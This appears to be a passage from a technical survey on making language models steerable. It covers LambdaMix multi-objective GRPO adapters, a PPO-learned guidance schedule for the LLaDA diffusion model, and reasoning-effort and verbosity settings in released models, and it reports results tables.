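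Newer models still benefit from this kind of training. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) presents LambdaMix, which combines mixed parameters with GRPO. LambdaMix leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, for each reward. In one task, Qwen models solved school mathematics problems while following two instructions about format, length or word use. With a 27-billion-parameter model, shifting the weight from instructions to mathematics raised correct answers from 47.0% to 95.3% and lowered compliance with the instructions from 97.8% to 74.5%.

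Karouzos and Aletras also trained five separate GRPO policies, one for each of five fixed balances. They measured each method by the area that its trade-offs cover on a graph of the two scores. On a 9-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix covered 0.810 and the separate policies covered 0.695. LambdaMix generated 32,000 answers during training, while the five policies generated 160,000 in total. The measure somewhat favours LambdaMix, because the researchers tested it at eleven settings and additional settings can only increase the area. On a task about helpful and harmless answers, though, a single LambdaMix setting with equal weights beat every separate policy on both scores.

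They then changed the adapter mixture and the reward weights separately during training. These are the differences between the highest and lowest scores that a user could reach on the mathematics task by changing the mixture:

| What varied during training | Correct answers | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights together | 28.7 points | 11.0 points |
| Mixture only | 5.0 points | 2.0 points |
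| Reward weights only | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |

If only the mixture varies, every mixture earns reward for the same behaviour, so the reward does not encourage them to differ. If only the reward weights vary, the model receives no information about which balance will be rewarded. This resembles the headline-length problem, where a model partly ignored the control code because the article already suggested a length. Reinforcement learning makes a model steerable only if the condition helps it earn a higher reward.

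### Learning how strongly to apply a condition

Reinforcement learning can also adjust a supervised model's control without changing the model. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, tried this with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Instead of writing from left to right, LLaDA starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over many steps. At each step, the program can strengthen the effect of a condition c by comparing the model's predictions with and without it:

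guided log-probability = log p(y) + (1 + γ) × ( log p(y | c) − log p(y) )

The program then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. With γ = 0, this is ordinary conditioning. By Bayes' rule, guidance raises p(c | y) to the power 1 + γ, so at a single step, increasing γ works like lowering β to 1 / (1 + γ) in the formula for the best policy. Too much guidance can degrade the text, just as a weak KL penalty can.

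Developers usually fix γ in advance. Zhou and Van de Cruys trained a small network with PPO to choose it from 13 values between 0 and 3, at 30 points during generation. Its inputs included how much of the text was finished and, for example, how many keywords the text contained. It received a reward only at the end, for control, fluency and, where relevant, keeping the original meaning. They then averaged its choices into one schedule per task, so the final system doesn't adjust γ for individual texts.

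They tested these schedules on sentences with ten required keywords, on shortening sentences to between 40% and 80% of their length, and on reversing the sentiment of reviews. The table shows success rates, with perplexity in brackets:

| Task | Best fixed γ | Most accurate hand-made schedule | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 71.4% (61) | 73.8% (62) | 74.6% (56) |
| Length | 76.0% (302) | 87.2% (379) | 92.8% (206) |
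| Positive to negative | 99.0% (185) | 98.6% (151) | 99.4% (145) |
| Negative to positive | 32.8% (137) | 38.6% (163) | 40.2% (110) |

Length control improved a lot, and the text also became more fluent by this measure. For keywords, the lead over the best hand-made schedule is about four sentences in a test of 500, which could be chance. Six in ten attempts to make a negative review positive still failed, so better timing can't fully make up for a model that responds weakly to a request.

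The best timing depended on the attribute. For length and keywords, the learned guidance rose during the first half of generation and then fell. For sentiment, it started high and declined. This seems plausible, since a few early words can set the tone of a review, while length depends on the structure of the whole sentence. But Zhou and Van de Cruys compared their schedules only with other ways of setting γ and did not train LLaDA itself with labels or rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned guidance can replace either method.

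### Effort and verbosity settings

Some released models let users adjust how much they write. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes two open-weight models with low, medium and high reasoning effort, which developers set with one sentence in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation. Higher effort takes longer and gives better results. OpenAI trained the models with a supervised stage and a large reinforcement learning stage, but this account doesn't attribute the effort setting to either. HyperCLOVA X THINK's developers trained its control of reasoning length with rewards for matching a token budget.

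HelpSteer2 describes a verbosity setting trained with labels. The reward model rates each training answer's verbosity from 0 to 4, and the language model learns to write answers for those ratings. Wang and colleagues chose 2 as the default for both verbosity and complexity, although they had used 4 for an earlier model. Answers in the new ratings data were about three times as long as those in the old, and requesting 4 now gave worse results. The length that a verbosity of 4 produces depends on the texts that people rated, so a developer who replaces those texts has to choose the default again.
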